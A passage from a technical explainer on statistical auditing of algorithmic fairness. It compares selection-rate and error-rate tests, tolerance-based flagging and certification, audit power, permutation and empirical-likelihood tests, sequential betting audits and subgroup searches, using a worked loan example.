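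Other tests allow the same substitution. Pitsiorlas and colleagues calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap within it. It depends only on how many people from each group the auditor has seen and how many of them the system selected. To audit equal opportunity, they apply the same calculation to only the people with a positive label.

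Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, leave out the target and require the system's average output to be equal under two conditions. The conditions "in group A" and "in group B" give statistical parity, and adding "with a positive label" to both gives equal opportunity. Their test imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the system's decisions will differ between the next person from each group. If the averages are equal, the gambler can't expect to make money. At the 5% level, the auditor rejects equality if the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 dollars. Changing the metric changes only which people are compared. The definition does not cover predictive parity, which averages labels instead of the system's output.

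Sepehri and DiCiccio (2020), in *Interpretable Assessment of Fairness During Model Evaluation*, explain that one procedure can test many metrics because most of them are sums over individual people. With many people, these sums are approximately normally distributed, so the auditor can get a p-value in the standard way. They also define "equalized odds" twice, and their second formula is statistical parity. An audit report that states $L$, $G$ and $\theta$ makes clear which criterion the auditor tested.

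### Choosing the target

The loan data give a disparity of 6 points or a gap of 12, depending on whether the auditor compares a group with everyone or with the other group. If $\pi$ is the group's share of the people in the comparison, the overall rate is $\pi\,p_G + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{rest}}$, where $p_G$ and $p_{\text{rest}}$ are the rates inside and outside the group. Subtracting this from $p_G$ gives

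$$\varepsilon(G) = (1-\pi)\,(p_G - p_{\text{rest}}).$$

When the two groups are the same size, each group's disparity is half the gap between their rates. If group A made up 90% of applicants and the selection rates stayed at 50% and 38%, group A would be only 1.2 points above the overall rate and group B 10.8 points below it, because the larger group largely determines the overall rate.

A test of exact equality gives the same result whether the auditor compares the group with the overall rate or with the rest of the population. In the loan example, the disparity from the overall rate is half the gap, but its standard error is also half as large, so $z$ is 5.4 either way. This holds only if the auditor accounts for having estimated the 44% overall rate from the same applicants. Treating 44% as a known constant would give a $z$ of 3.8.

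The choice does matter when the auditor applies a tolerance. With two groups of equal size, allowing each to be 5 points from the average permits a gap of 10 points between them. The same tolerance can also be stricter for one metric than for another. Suppose group B's true positive rate were 68% instead of 80%, 12 points below group A's. Because group A has 500 of the 800 positive labels, its rate would be 4.5 points above the overall rate and group B's would be 7.5 points below. A 12-point gap in selection rates would put both groups 6 points from the average. With a tolerance of 5 points, both groups would be outside the limit for selection rates, but only group B would be for true positive rates.

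A third possible target is the rate of a named reference group. When Cherian and Candès audit COMPAS for predictive parity, they compare black defendants with white defendants, because Northpointe's claim was about those two groups. Among the 2,525 black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, they find with 90% confidence that black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend. For false positive rates, they instead use the average rate over all defendants who did not reoffend, which suits a search across many overlapping subgroups because every subgroup has the same target.

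Using the group with the highest rate as the reference, as New York City's rules do, exaggerates disparities when there are many small groups. Suppose a system selects 44% of people in each of ten groups, and the audit set has 100 people from each. By chance alone, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 15 points on average, and the lowest will typically be around 70% of the highest. Picking the reference group in advance avoids this problem.

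Kearns and colleagues use the overall rate as the target and multiply the absolute disparity by the group's share of the population. In the loan example, this gives the 6-point disparity a score of 3, the same as a 30-point disparity in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Their measure suits an auditor who cares about how many people a disparity affects, but it can make a large disparity in a small group look minor.

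### Difference or ratio

An auditor can turn a ratio into a disparity by including the ratio in the target. The four-fifths rule compares group B's selection rate with 80% of group A's, so the target $\theta$ is $0.8 \times 50\% = 40\%$ and the disparity is $38 - 40 = -2$ points. Group B's rate falls short of the target, just as its ratio of 76% falls short of 80%. The test in Cherian and Candès can be used with this target because it works for any target that is a smooth function of averages.

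A ratio, like a difference, depends on the choice of target. Group B's selection rate is 76% of group A's but 86% of the overall rate, so the ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold in the first comparison and clears it in the second. A ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. The refusal rates are 50% for group A and 62% for group B, and the lower is 81% of the higher. The difference between the groups is 12 points either way.

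*Common fairness metrics*, the user guide to the open-source Python package Fairlearn, also warns against treating 80% as a general standard of fairness. A ratio is still useful when selection is rare, because a difference of one percentage point can then mean that members of one group are twice as likely to be selected. Reporting both groups' selection rates lets readers calculate either the difference or the ratio.

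### What the toolkits compute

By default, Fairlearn's function for statistical parity subtracts the lowest group selection rate from the highest, which gives 12 points for the loan data. It can instead compare each group's rate with the overall rate and return the largest difference, which is 6 points. For equalized odds, Fairlearn calculates the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, then returns the larger by default or their average as an option.

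Fairlearn's user guide demonstrates the functions on 18 made-up people in three groups. The first row gives the results printed in the guide, and the other rows can be calculated from the same data.

| Calculation | Statistical parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest group minus lowest, larger of the two error-rate gaps | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Highest group minus lowest, average of the two error-rate gaps | 0.25 | 0.60 |
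| Largest distance from the overall rate, larger of the two error-rate gaps | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Largest distance from the overall rate, average of the two error-rate gaps | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The equalized odds difference here is 1, the largest possible value, but it depends on just three people. One group has two people with a negative label, both selected, and another has one, who was not selected. Fairlearn's equalized odds ratio, which by default is the smaller of two ratios, is 0 for these data. None of these functions returns a p-value or a confidence interval, so the auditor has to calculate the uncertainty separately.

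Taking the larger gap is closer to the definition of equalized odds than averaging the gaps, because a system can pass on the average while one gap is nearly twice the tolerance. The R package yardstick also uses a maximum.

AIF360, an open-source toolkit that IBM started, requires the auditor to name a privileged and an unprivileged group. It offers the larger of the true positive and false positive gaps, the average of their absolute values and their signed average. The signed average can be zero even when equalized odds is violated. Suppose the loan system became less accurate for group B and approved 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default, while group A's rates stayed at 80% and 20%. The true positive gap would be −10 points and the false positive gap +10, so the signed average would be zero, while the other two measures would both be 10 points.

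AIF360's documentation nevertheless describes a signed average of zero as equality of odds. In 2024 a user opened an issue in AIF360's tracker objecting that the toolkit wrongly presents this measure as a relaxed form of equalized odds. While discussing a change to their own code, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, Fairlearn's developers noticed that signed differences can cancel out and chose to average absolute values. One of them recommended calculating the two error rates separately to show any trade-off between them.

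### What changes with the metric

The two metrics use the same test procedure, but their null hypotheses are different claims, so rejecting one gives an auditor no grounds for rejecting or accepting the other. In the loan example, $z$ is 5.4 in the test of equal selection rates and 0 in the test of equal true positive rates.

The metrics also differ in how much data they can use, because each error rate is calculated only from people with one label. The standard error of the gap is 2.2 points for selection rates, 2.9 for true positive rates and 2.3 for false positive rates. Restricting the data to positive labels removes more people from group B, which has the lower base rate, so its true positive rate is less precise than group A's.

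Rejecting the null hypothesis means something different for each metric, since different base rates can explain unequal selection rates and errors in the labels can explain unequal true positive rates. For both metrics, the formula only compares groups with each other. Kearns and colleagues point out that a system that selects everyone, or no one, satisfies all their constraints. For example, a lender that refuses every applicant has zero disparity in selection rates and in both error rates.

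### Labels and scores with many values

The calculation so far assumes yes-or-no decisions and labels. If the system outputs a score, equal averages are a weak requirement. Suppose everyone in one group scores 50, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 100. The averages are equal, but with a cut-off of 60 the system selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. Full statistical parity for a score requires that, for every cut-off, the same share of each group scores at or above it. Each cut-off gives one disparity, where $L$ is 1 if the person's score is at or above that cut-off.

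Equalized odds is harder to audit when the label has many values, because the auditor has to compare people with the same label. If the label is a person's medical costs in dollars, there may be no two people with the same label. The auditor then has to return to the underlying definition, in which the system's output is independent of the group given the label. Statisticians call this *conditional independence* and write it

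$$\hat Y \perp A \mid Y,$$

where $\hat Y$ is the system's output, $A$ is the person's group and $Y$ is the label.

Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, test it as follows:

1. Split the audit set in two. On the first part, fit a model that predicts the system's output from each person's label and group.
2. On the second part, measure the model's average squared error.
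3. Replace each person's group in the second part with a random one, drawn according to how common each group is among people with that label. Measure the error again, and repeat this many times.
4. Count the random versions whose error is no larger than the real one. Add one to the count, and divide by the number of random versions plus one. The result is the p-value.

The random groups are drawn without using the system's output, so they satisfy equalized odds by construction. If the real groups also satisfy it, they are equivalent to one more random draw, so their error is equally likely to have any rank. If the real groups help predict the output, their error is smaller than almost all the random groups' errors, and the p-value is small.

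Romano and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which 90% of people belonged to one group. An ordinary linear model had a typical error of 1.79 for the majority and 5.48 for the minority, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. A model they trained to satisfy equalized odds had errors of 3.41 and 3.31, and the p-value was 0.476. The fairer model was less accurate overall, with a typical error of 3.40 compared with 2.40 for the ordinary model.

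The same procedure tests statistical parity if the auditor draws the random groups without regard to the label. Likewise, in the yes-or-no case, the auditor switches from equalized odds to statistical parity by no longer separating people by label.

The test does not measure disparity in percentage points, so the auditor cannot compare its result with a tolerance. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss violations, and that nobody knew how to certify equalized odds for labels with many values or to put an exact bound on a violation. A p-value of 0.476 therefore does not certify that the algorithm satisfies equalized odds. The p-value also depends on how well the auditor can estimate the share of each group at each label value, which is difficult when some values are rare.

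An auditor can condition on variables other than labels, as in conditional statistical parity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests whether a ranking is independent of protected attributes among people with the same task-relevant features. One of its simulations covers the extreme case where those features fully determine the protected attribute, so the correct result is independence even if the ranking uses the protected attribute directly.

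### Criteria outside the formula

Some fairness criteria are defined on pairs of people, not as averages over individuals. *Individual fairness*, for example, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Cherian and Candès say that sampled decisions can't test this definition, but that an auditor could check whether it usually holds for pairs within a protected group. They also say their statistical method extends to pairs. The auditor would still have to decide which people count as similar. The ranking measure that Corbett-Davies and Goel used on the Broward County defendants is also defined on pairs.

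*Fairness through unawareness* requires only that the system not use the group as an input. The auditor can check this by inspecting the system, but cannot establish it from any disparity.

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. An audit set contains only the decisions the system actually made. An auditor who can query the system can change the group on an application and submit it again. But the auditor needs a causal model to work out which other details, such as income or postcode, would have changed too.

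## Testing one group against a tolerance

An auditor who has a disparity and its standard error must still choose which claim to try to reject. There are three candidates, and they do not all lead to the same verdict. Suppose the auditor of the loan system compares group B with group A and sets the tolerance, δ, at 5 percentage points. Let $d$ be the size of the observed gap and $s$ its standard error.

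| Null hypothesis | Test statistic | What rejecting it means | Selection rates ($d = 12$, $s = 2.2$) | True positive rates ($d = 0$, $s = 2.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true gap is zero | $d/s$ | Some gap exists | 5.4 | 0 |
| The true gap is at most δ | $(d-\delta)/s$ | The auditor flags the group | 3.2 | −1.7 |
| The true gap is at least δ | $(\delta-d)/s$ | The auditor certifies the group | −3.2 | 1.7 |

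At the 5% level, the cut-off for testing exact parity is 1.96, because a gap in either direction counts against parity. The cut-off for the two tests against a tolerance is 1.645, the value that a standard normal statistic exceeds 5% of the time.

### Flagging

The selection gap exceeds the tolerance by 7 points, or 3.2 standard errors, so the auditor flags group B. The risk of a false flag is highest, at 5%, when the true gap is exactly 5 points. Tang and colleagues prove in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that for any smaller gap, the risk shrinks towards zero as the audit set grows.

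They also recommend reporting the smallest gap that the data support, which here is $12 - 1.645 \times 2.2 = 8.4$ points, with 95% confidence. If this lower bound had been 3 points, the auditor could say that a gap exists but not that it exceeds the tolerance.

Tang and colleagues call this procedure "violation certification", meaning that it certifies that the system broke the limit. The term can mislead because in their earlier paper, a certificate meant that the system had passed.

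The verdict also depends on the target. Against the overall selection rate, group B's disparity is 6 points and its standard error is 1.1, so the statistic is $(6-5)/1.1 = 0.9$ and the auditor does not flag the group. When the overall rate is the target, the formula for the standard error that Cherian and Candès give simplifies to

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(1-2\pi)\,\mathrm{Var}(L \mid G) + \pi\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}{|G|}},$$

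where $\pi$ is the group's share of the audit set.

### Certifying

To certify the group, the auditor must rule out a gap of 5 points or more in either direction. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends running two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +5 and one against a gap of −5, and certifying the group only if both tests reject. Donald Schuirmann introduced the method in 1987 for drug regulators, who need evidence that two versions of a drug act alike.

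The true positive rates in the loan data are both 80%, so the two tests give the same statistic, $5/2.92 = 1.71$. This is above 1.645, so the auditor certifies. The auditor can also do this check with a confidence interval. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −4.8 to 4.8 points, which is inside the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. The 95% interval extends 5.7 points each way, which is outside the tolerance.

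An auditor who runs both kinds of test can reach three verdicts, which Huang and Hooker call pass, fail and insufficient information. A group passes if the 90% interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. The small audit with 100 people in each group gives insufficient information, because its 90% interval runs from about 0.5 to 23.5 points. Huang and Hooker insist that this outcome is not a pass and should lead to more data collection.

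*Same Model, Different People* (2026) gives a further reason to report the third verdict separately. It reran fairness audits after changing how the computer carried out a model's arithmetic, for example its numerical precision. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the 5-point limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. The verdicts were split this way after the results were in, and many of them share the same records, so the numbers are only suggestive.

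### Why finding no gap certifies nothing

In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues propose granting a certificate whenever the test fails to reject exact parity, without testing the third null hypothesis. The table gives the chance that a system gets a certificate under this rule and under the two one-sided tests with a 5-point tolerance.

| People in each group | True rates 50% and 38%, parity rule | True rates 50% and 38%, tolerance rule | True rates both 44%, parity rule | True rates both 44%, tolerance rule |
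|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 500 | 3% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 0% | 95% | 46% |
| 2,000 | under 0.1% | 0% | 95% | 88% |

Under the parity rule, a provider with a 12-point gap is more likely than not to be certified if it can limit the audit to 100 people per group. A larger audit doesn't help a fair provider, whose chance of being certified stays at 95%.

The tolerance rule reverses these incentives, but it makes systems hard to certify when groups are small. With 500 people in each group, even a perfectly fair system cannot get a certificate, because 1.645 standard errors is more than 5 points. Huang and Hooker think the burden of proof should fall on the firm. That is reasonable when the firm can collect more data, but less so when a minority has few members. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, which also favors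 the stricter rule.

Companies have begun to audit this way. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company's audit of its own software, which helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment in advance. The audit found no statistically significant difference in error rates by sex, age, race or socioeconomic status. The company did not rely on that result, but also checked whether each 95% confidence interval for the difference fell within 5 percentage points of zero, and all of them did. For race, the interval was much wider and the audit's power was low, which the company attributed to the small subgroup. Low power is a reason to distrust a non-significant result, but an interval that lies inside the tolerance still rules out gaps larger than the tolerance.

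### Two tests for equalized odds

An audit of equalized odds tests two gaps, and the verdict determines whether the auditor has to divide the 5% chance of error between them.

One gap above the tolerance is enough to flag a group. Suppose both true gaps are exactly 5 points, so that any flag is false. The two tests use different people, so their false alarms are independent. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%. The usual remedy is to run each test at the 2.5% level, which raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 1.96.

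The higher cut-off can change the result. If the system had approved 69% of the people in group B who would repay, the true positive gap would be 11 points and the test statistic would be 1.87. An auditor who tested only true positive rates would flag the group, but one who also tested false positive rates and split the significance level between the two tests would not.

The auditor certifies a system for equalized odds only if both gaps pass the test for being within the tolerance, and each test can use the full 5% level. An unfair system has at least one gap that is too large, and the test of that gap wrongly passes it at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other test to pass too can only make a certificate harder to get. In the loan example, the statistics are 1.71 for true positives and 2.13 for false positives. Both exceed the critical value of 1.645, so the auditor certifies the system.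 Splitting the 5% between the tests is unnecessary and would raise the critical value to 1.96, so the auditor would refuse the certificate because of the true-positive result.

The same reasoning applies whenever a system must meet several conditions together. Huang and Hooker require an insurer's prices to pass tests of both the dollar gap and the ratio between groups, without splitting the significance level between the tests. Flagging many groups at once does need a correction, and it must be stronger than halving the level.

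The auditor also has to check for a gap in the other direction, since group A could be the one that is worse off. At a tolerance of zero, the auditor has to split the significance level between the two directions, which is why the test of exact parity uses 1.96. At a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor can use the full level in each direction with almost no increase in the false alarm rate. A system that truly favors group A by 5 points will almost never appear to favor group B by 8.6 points, the gap at which the auditor would flag it.

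### What the audit can detect

An auditor should work out beforehand how large a gap must be for the audit to be likely to detect it. The test rejects exact parity 80% of the time when the true gap is 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.84 above the cut-off of 1.96.

| Percentage points, except the last row | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
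| Smallest gap that rejects exact parity with 80% power | 6.2 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Smallest gap that leads to a flag with 80% power | 10.5 | 13.2 | 11.6 |
| Chance of certifying a system with no gap | 46% | 5% | 38% |

The third row uses the 5-point tolerance, and for the two error rates it also uses the split level. An audit of 2,000 people would therefore probably not flag a true positive rate that is 10 points lower in group B, twice the gap the auditor has agreed to accept.

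The last row shows that even if the loan system's error rates are truly equal, only about 2% of audits this size would certify equalized odds, because the observed gaps have to be almost exactly zero. If the system had refused one more of the 300 people in group B who would repay, the statistic would have fallen to 1.59 and the system would have lost its certificate. For an 80% chance of certifying equal true positive rates, the auditor needs about 1,100 people with a positive label in each group. At a base rate of 30%, that means about 3,700 applicants from group B.

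Huang and Hooker's planning formula is too optimistic here because it accounts for only one edge of the tolerance, while the estimate has to be far enough from both −5 and +5. For the loan audit, the formula gives a 53% chance of certifying equal true positive rates, but the actual chance is 5%.

Clinical audits have the same limit. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing tool for medical risk models, calculates the smallest detectable gap from the number of positive labels in the smallest group, since that number limits how precisely the true positive rate can be estimated. In its simulations, 8,000 patients per group gave 73% power to detect a 5-point violation of equalized odds, and no subgroup in its benchmark was that large. The direction of the result is right, but its table needs care because it lists a smallest detectable gap of 4.6 points for 1,000 patients per group, yet gives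 only 15% power to detect a 5-point gap at that size.

### Wald tests and permutation tests

The tests so far are *Wald tests*, which divide an estimate by its standard error and treat the result as normally distributed. They work well for the loan data but badly for small counts. If a group has only 12 people who would repay and the system approves all of them, the estimated variance is zero, as though the auditor knew the group's true positive rate exactly.

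Standard errors can also be wrong when an auditor uses regression to adjust for other factors. Huang and Hooker point out that a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer, so the differences a regression leaves unexplained are not the random noise that the textbook formula assumes. In quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, the textbook standard errors were wrong by a factor of up to 2.6, some too large and some too small. When the regression contains only group membership, the basic version of their correction is the same as the formula that uses each group's own variance, which gives the 2.2 points used here.

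A *permutation test* does not rely on the normal distribution. The auditor shuffles the group labels at random many times and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling simulates a world in which the two groups are alike in every respect. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, distinguish this *strong* null hypothesis from the *weak* null that a particular rate is equal, which is usually what the auditor cares about. For selection rates the two hypotheses are equivalent, because a yes-or-no decision has no other property that could differ. For error rates, if the base rates differ, the strong null is false even when the error rates are equal.

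In their simulation, two groups of 200 people had base rates of 80% and 20%, and the classifier had a true positive rate of 90% in both, so any rejection was a false alarm. The real groups contained about 160 and 40 positive labels, so the gap in true positive rates had a standard error of 5.3 points. After shuffling, each group had about 100 positive labels, and the standard error fell to 4.2 points. Because the shuffled gaps varied less than the real one, the test rejected 12.2% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

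The solution is to *studentize*, or divide every gap, real or shuffled, by its own estimated standard error before comparing them. This lowered the false alarm rate to 4.9%, compared with 10.8% for a basic bootstrap, which resamples people from each group with replacement. DiCiccio and colleagues also tested FairTest, an open-source tool that did not studentize. It reported a correlation between a protected attribute and the model's errors 75% of the time on simulated data that had none.

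For true positive rates, a simpler solution is to delete everyone with a negative label before shuffling. This keeps the number of positive labels in each group fixed, which removes the problem for yes-or-no decisions. However, neither version can flag or certify a group against a tolerance as it stands, because shuffling always simulates exact parity.

### Empirical likelihood

Tang and colleagues propose a test that needs no explicit standard error. *Empirical likelihood* gives each person in the audit set a weight and asks how far the weights must move from equality to make the group's disparity match a hypothetical value. The further they have to move, the less plausible the value. For yes-or-no decisions and a known target, the calculation comes down to one formula. If the system selects $k$ of the group's $n$ members and the hypothetical rate is $p$, the statistic is

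$$\ell = 2\left[k \ln\frac{k/n}{p} + (n-k)\ln\frac{1-k/n}{1-p}\right].$$

Suppose the auditor knows that group A's selection rate is 50%, so the lowest acceptable rate for group B is 45%. With $k = 380$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the statistic is 20.1. This exceeds the 5% cut-off of 2.71, which is 1.645 squared, so the auditor flags group B.

In the published comparison, empirical likelihood was more accurate than the bootstrap and, with some qualification, faster. Tang and colleagues simulated data sets of 2,000 to 8,000 people in 2, 5 or 10 groups. The 95% confidence regions from empirical likelihood contained the true disparities 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. A faster approximation, *empirical Euclidean likelihood*, did well in most settings, but its coverage fell to 91% with 10 groups and 2,000 people.

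| Minutes to run the simulation | Bootstrap | Empirical likelihood | Euclidean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 4,000 people | 34.8 | 0.94 | 0.011 |
| 10 groups, 4,000 people | 50.4 | 28.3 | 0.039 |
| 10 groups, 400 people | 4.1 | 5.5 | 0.007 |

Ordinary empirical likelihood is thus slower than the bootstrap when there are many groups and few people. All these simulations measured the squared error of a numerical prediction against a fixed target of zero. Audits usually test selection rates against a target that the auditor has to estimate, and the simulations did not cover that case.

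Tang and colleagues' method is not valid when the auditor estimates the target from the same audit set, although they state that it is. In the loan example, the square root of 20.1 is about 4.5, but the auditor gets only 3.2 after also allowing for uncertainty in group A's rate. Their analysis of COMPAS has the same weakness. From 2,174 defendants rated high risk, they conclude that black defendants were between 1.8 and 5.8 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. With about 60% of each group reoffending, a gap between two groups that total 2,174 people has a standard error of at least 2.1 points. The interval should extend more than 4 points each way and would then include zero.

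Their October paper adds the missing condition, that the error in estimating the target must be much smaller than ordinary sampling error. A rate calculated from the same audit set does not satisfy it, so an auditor should use the method only with a fixed target or one estimated from a far larger data set.

The October paper also offers two tests for early warnings, where missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm. With the settings in its simulations, the more sensitive test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the gap is within the tolerance and 12.6% of the time when the gap is exactly at the limit. An ordinary one-sided test is a better choice. If the auditor sets its level at 12.6%, it detects a gap two standard errors beyond the tolerance 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the new test, and it raises fewer false alarms well inside the tolerance. Some of the new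 test's false alarms don't help it detect violations, because one of its components compares members of the group only with each other, which doesn't measure how the system treats the group.

### Stopping early

These tests assume that the auditor fixes the number of people in advance and looks at the result once. Auditors who pay for each query, or who monitor a system in use, would rather stop as soon as the evidence is clear. If they run an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first rejection, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. In experiments by Chugg and colleagues, repeating an uncorrected permutation test on each new batch of data sometimes gave a false positive rate above 50%.

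Their betting test allows the auditor to look after every person. Each new pair of people, one from each group, multiplies the imaginary gambler's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(D_A - D_B),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The gambler chooses the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the pair, using only earlier results. If the selection rates are equal, average wealth stays at the starting dollar whatever the stakes, and a result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth *ever* reaches 20 dollars to 1 in 20. This is why the auditor can check as often as they like.

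In the loan example, 31% of pairs contain an approval from group A and a refusal from group B, and 19% the reverse. The best constant stake is 0.24, and a gambler who knew this would reach 20 dollars after roughly 200 pairs. Chugg and colleagues' gambler has to learn the stake along the way, so takes longer.

To test against a tolerance δ, Chugg and colleagues subtract δ from the difference before multiplying by the stake, so the gambler profits only if the gap is larger than δ. They play one game for each direction and split the significance level between the two games, which raises the wealth needed for a rejection from 20 dollars to 40. With a tolerance of 5 points, the ideal gambler needs about 740 pairs from the loan data instead of 200. The expected time grows roughly with $1/(\Delta-\delta)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap, so a system just over the limit can take a very long time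 to flag.

If the budget runs out first, the auditor can draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and, in the test of exact parity, reject if wealth is at least $20U$ dollars. A wealth of 10 dollars then gives a 50% chance of rejection. This rule keeps the false alarm rate below 5%, but a provider might reasonably object to a verdict that depends on chance.

Chugg and colleagues test only for violations. An auditor could also reverse the bets so that the gambler profits when the gap is smaller than δ, and certify a system once the gambler had reached 20 dollars in the games for both directions. No split is needed, for the same reason as in equalized odds.

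### A likelihood-ratio audit and its query costs

Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a sequential audit that can either flag a violation or certify compliance. After each query, the auditor finds the best-fitting pair of rates with a gap above 5 points and the best-fitting pair with a gap of at most 5, then takes the logarithm of the first pair's likelihood divided by the second's. The auditor declares a violation if this statistic reaches 2.77 and compliance if it falls to −1.56, and otherwise makes another query, up to 4,000. On the complete loan data, the statistic would be 5.0 for selection rates, which is a violation, and −1.4 for true positive rates, which is just short of compliance.

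They audited neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, comparing men and women in two data sets. One came from the 2018 American Community Survey in California, and the other was Adult, a common benchmark. Each audit sampled people at random from the test data, but audits of true positive rates sampled only people with a positive label. They repeated each audit 20 times.

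| Data and model | Metric | Gap in the full test data | Average queries | Violation | Compliance | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, robust model | Selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Survey, unstable model | Selection rate | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Adult, robust model | Selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adult, unstable model | Selection rate | 17.1 points | 215 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
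| Survey, robust model | True positive rate | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Survey, unstable model | True positive rate | 0.9 points | 1,257 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Adult, robust model | True positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Adult, unstable model | True positive rate | 8.2 points | 2,492 | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The number of queries needed depends mainly on how far the gap is from the tolerance. A 17-point gap in selection rates took about 200 queries, and a 9-point gap took more than ten times as many. True positive rates appear harder to audit partly because only positive labels count, which shrinks the pool, and partly because these models' gaps were closer to the 5-point tolerance. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between the two metrics than it seems.

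Pitsiorlas and colleagues compare their sequential audit with one that uses the whole budget and gives the right answer 95% to 100% of the time. This comparison is uninformative for true positive rates in the Adult data. The budget covers all 3,362 people with a positive label, and the right answer is defined as the gap among those same people, so the full-budget audit cannot be wrong. The sequential audit can check all 3,362 people and still return no verdict, because its formulas treat them as a sample from a larger population.

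The likelihood-ratio audit has no exact guarantees on its error rates, as Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge. Its two thresholds come from a classical test that chooses between two fully specified hypotheses, with a 5% chance of a false violation and a 20% chance of a false pass. In the audit, each hypothesis covers a range of rates, and the auditor picks the best-fitting rates after seeing the data. The betting test keeps its 5% limit because the gambler must commit to each stake before seeing the result. In the survey data, the likelihood-ratio audit wrongly declared a violation in 2 of 20 runs on the model with a 0.9-point gap, too few runs to tell whether its true false-violation rate is above 5%.

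The thresholds also require less evidence to pass a system than to fail it. To find a violation, the data must be 16 times as likely under the better-fitting violation as under the better-fitting compliant rates. The ratio required for a pass, in the opposite direction, is less than 5. An auditor who agrees with Cherian and Candès that false certificates are the worse mistake would require more evidence to pass a system than to fail it.

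When the auditor could also see the raw scores that the network produces before converting them to probabilities, auditing the robust survey model's selection rates took an average of 708 queries instead of 2,349. With the same access, the audit of that model's true positive rates was inconclusive in most runs, although it had usually reached a conclusion from the decisions alone.

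## Searching many subgroups at once

A system can treat every group on the auditor's list equally and still treat a combination of those groups badly. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population that is half black and half white, and half male and half female, with race and sex unrelated. The system selects every black man, every white woman and nobody else.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
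|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by race and by sex each find a positive prediction rate of 50% in both groups, but an audit of the four combinations finds the largest gap possible. If the labels are coin flips unrelated to race and sex, the true and false positive rates equal the rates in the table, so separate audits of equalized odds by race and by sex also find no gap.

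Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, compare this to *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five black women sued over the company's seniority system. The evidence showed no discrimination against women in general but did show discrimination against black women hired after 1970. The court refused to let the plaintiffs sue specifically as black women, and the judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

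### Limiting the search

An auditor cannot demand parity for every possible set of people. Kearns and colleagues point out that any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. They therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule on protected attributes can describe. The rule can be a *conjunction*, such as "black and female and under 25", or a *halfspace*, which gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values and includes everyone whose total is above a cut-off.

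Even simple rules produce a huge number of subgroups. For each of 20 yes-or-no attributes, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no or ignore the attribute, which gives $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, subgroups.

Kearns and colleagues call a system fair if every subgroup $G$ in the chosen class satisfies

$$P(G)\,|\varepsilon(G)| \le \gamma,$$

where $P(G)$ is the subgroup's share of the population, $\varepsilon(G)$ is its disparity in selection rate from the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the limit. For false positive rates, the condition is

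$$P(G_0)\,|\varepsilon(G_0)| \le \gamma,$$

where $G_0$ contains the members of $G$ with a negative label.

In the race and sex example, each combination contains a quarter of the population and has a selection rate 50 points from the overall rate, so it scores 0.125. With coin-flip labels, each combination's negatives make up only an eighth of the population, so the same 50-point disparity in false positive rates scores 0.0625. An auditor who uses the same $\gamma$ for both metrics is therefore more lenient on false positives.

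Because the scores are weighted by subgroup size, the amount of data needed to estimate them all to a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of conjunctions grows exponentially. Computing time remains a problem.

### Why the search is a prediction problem

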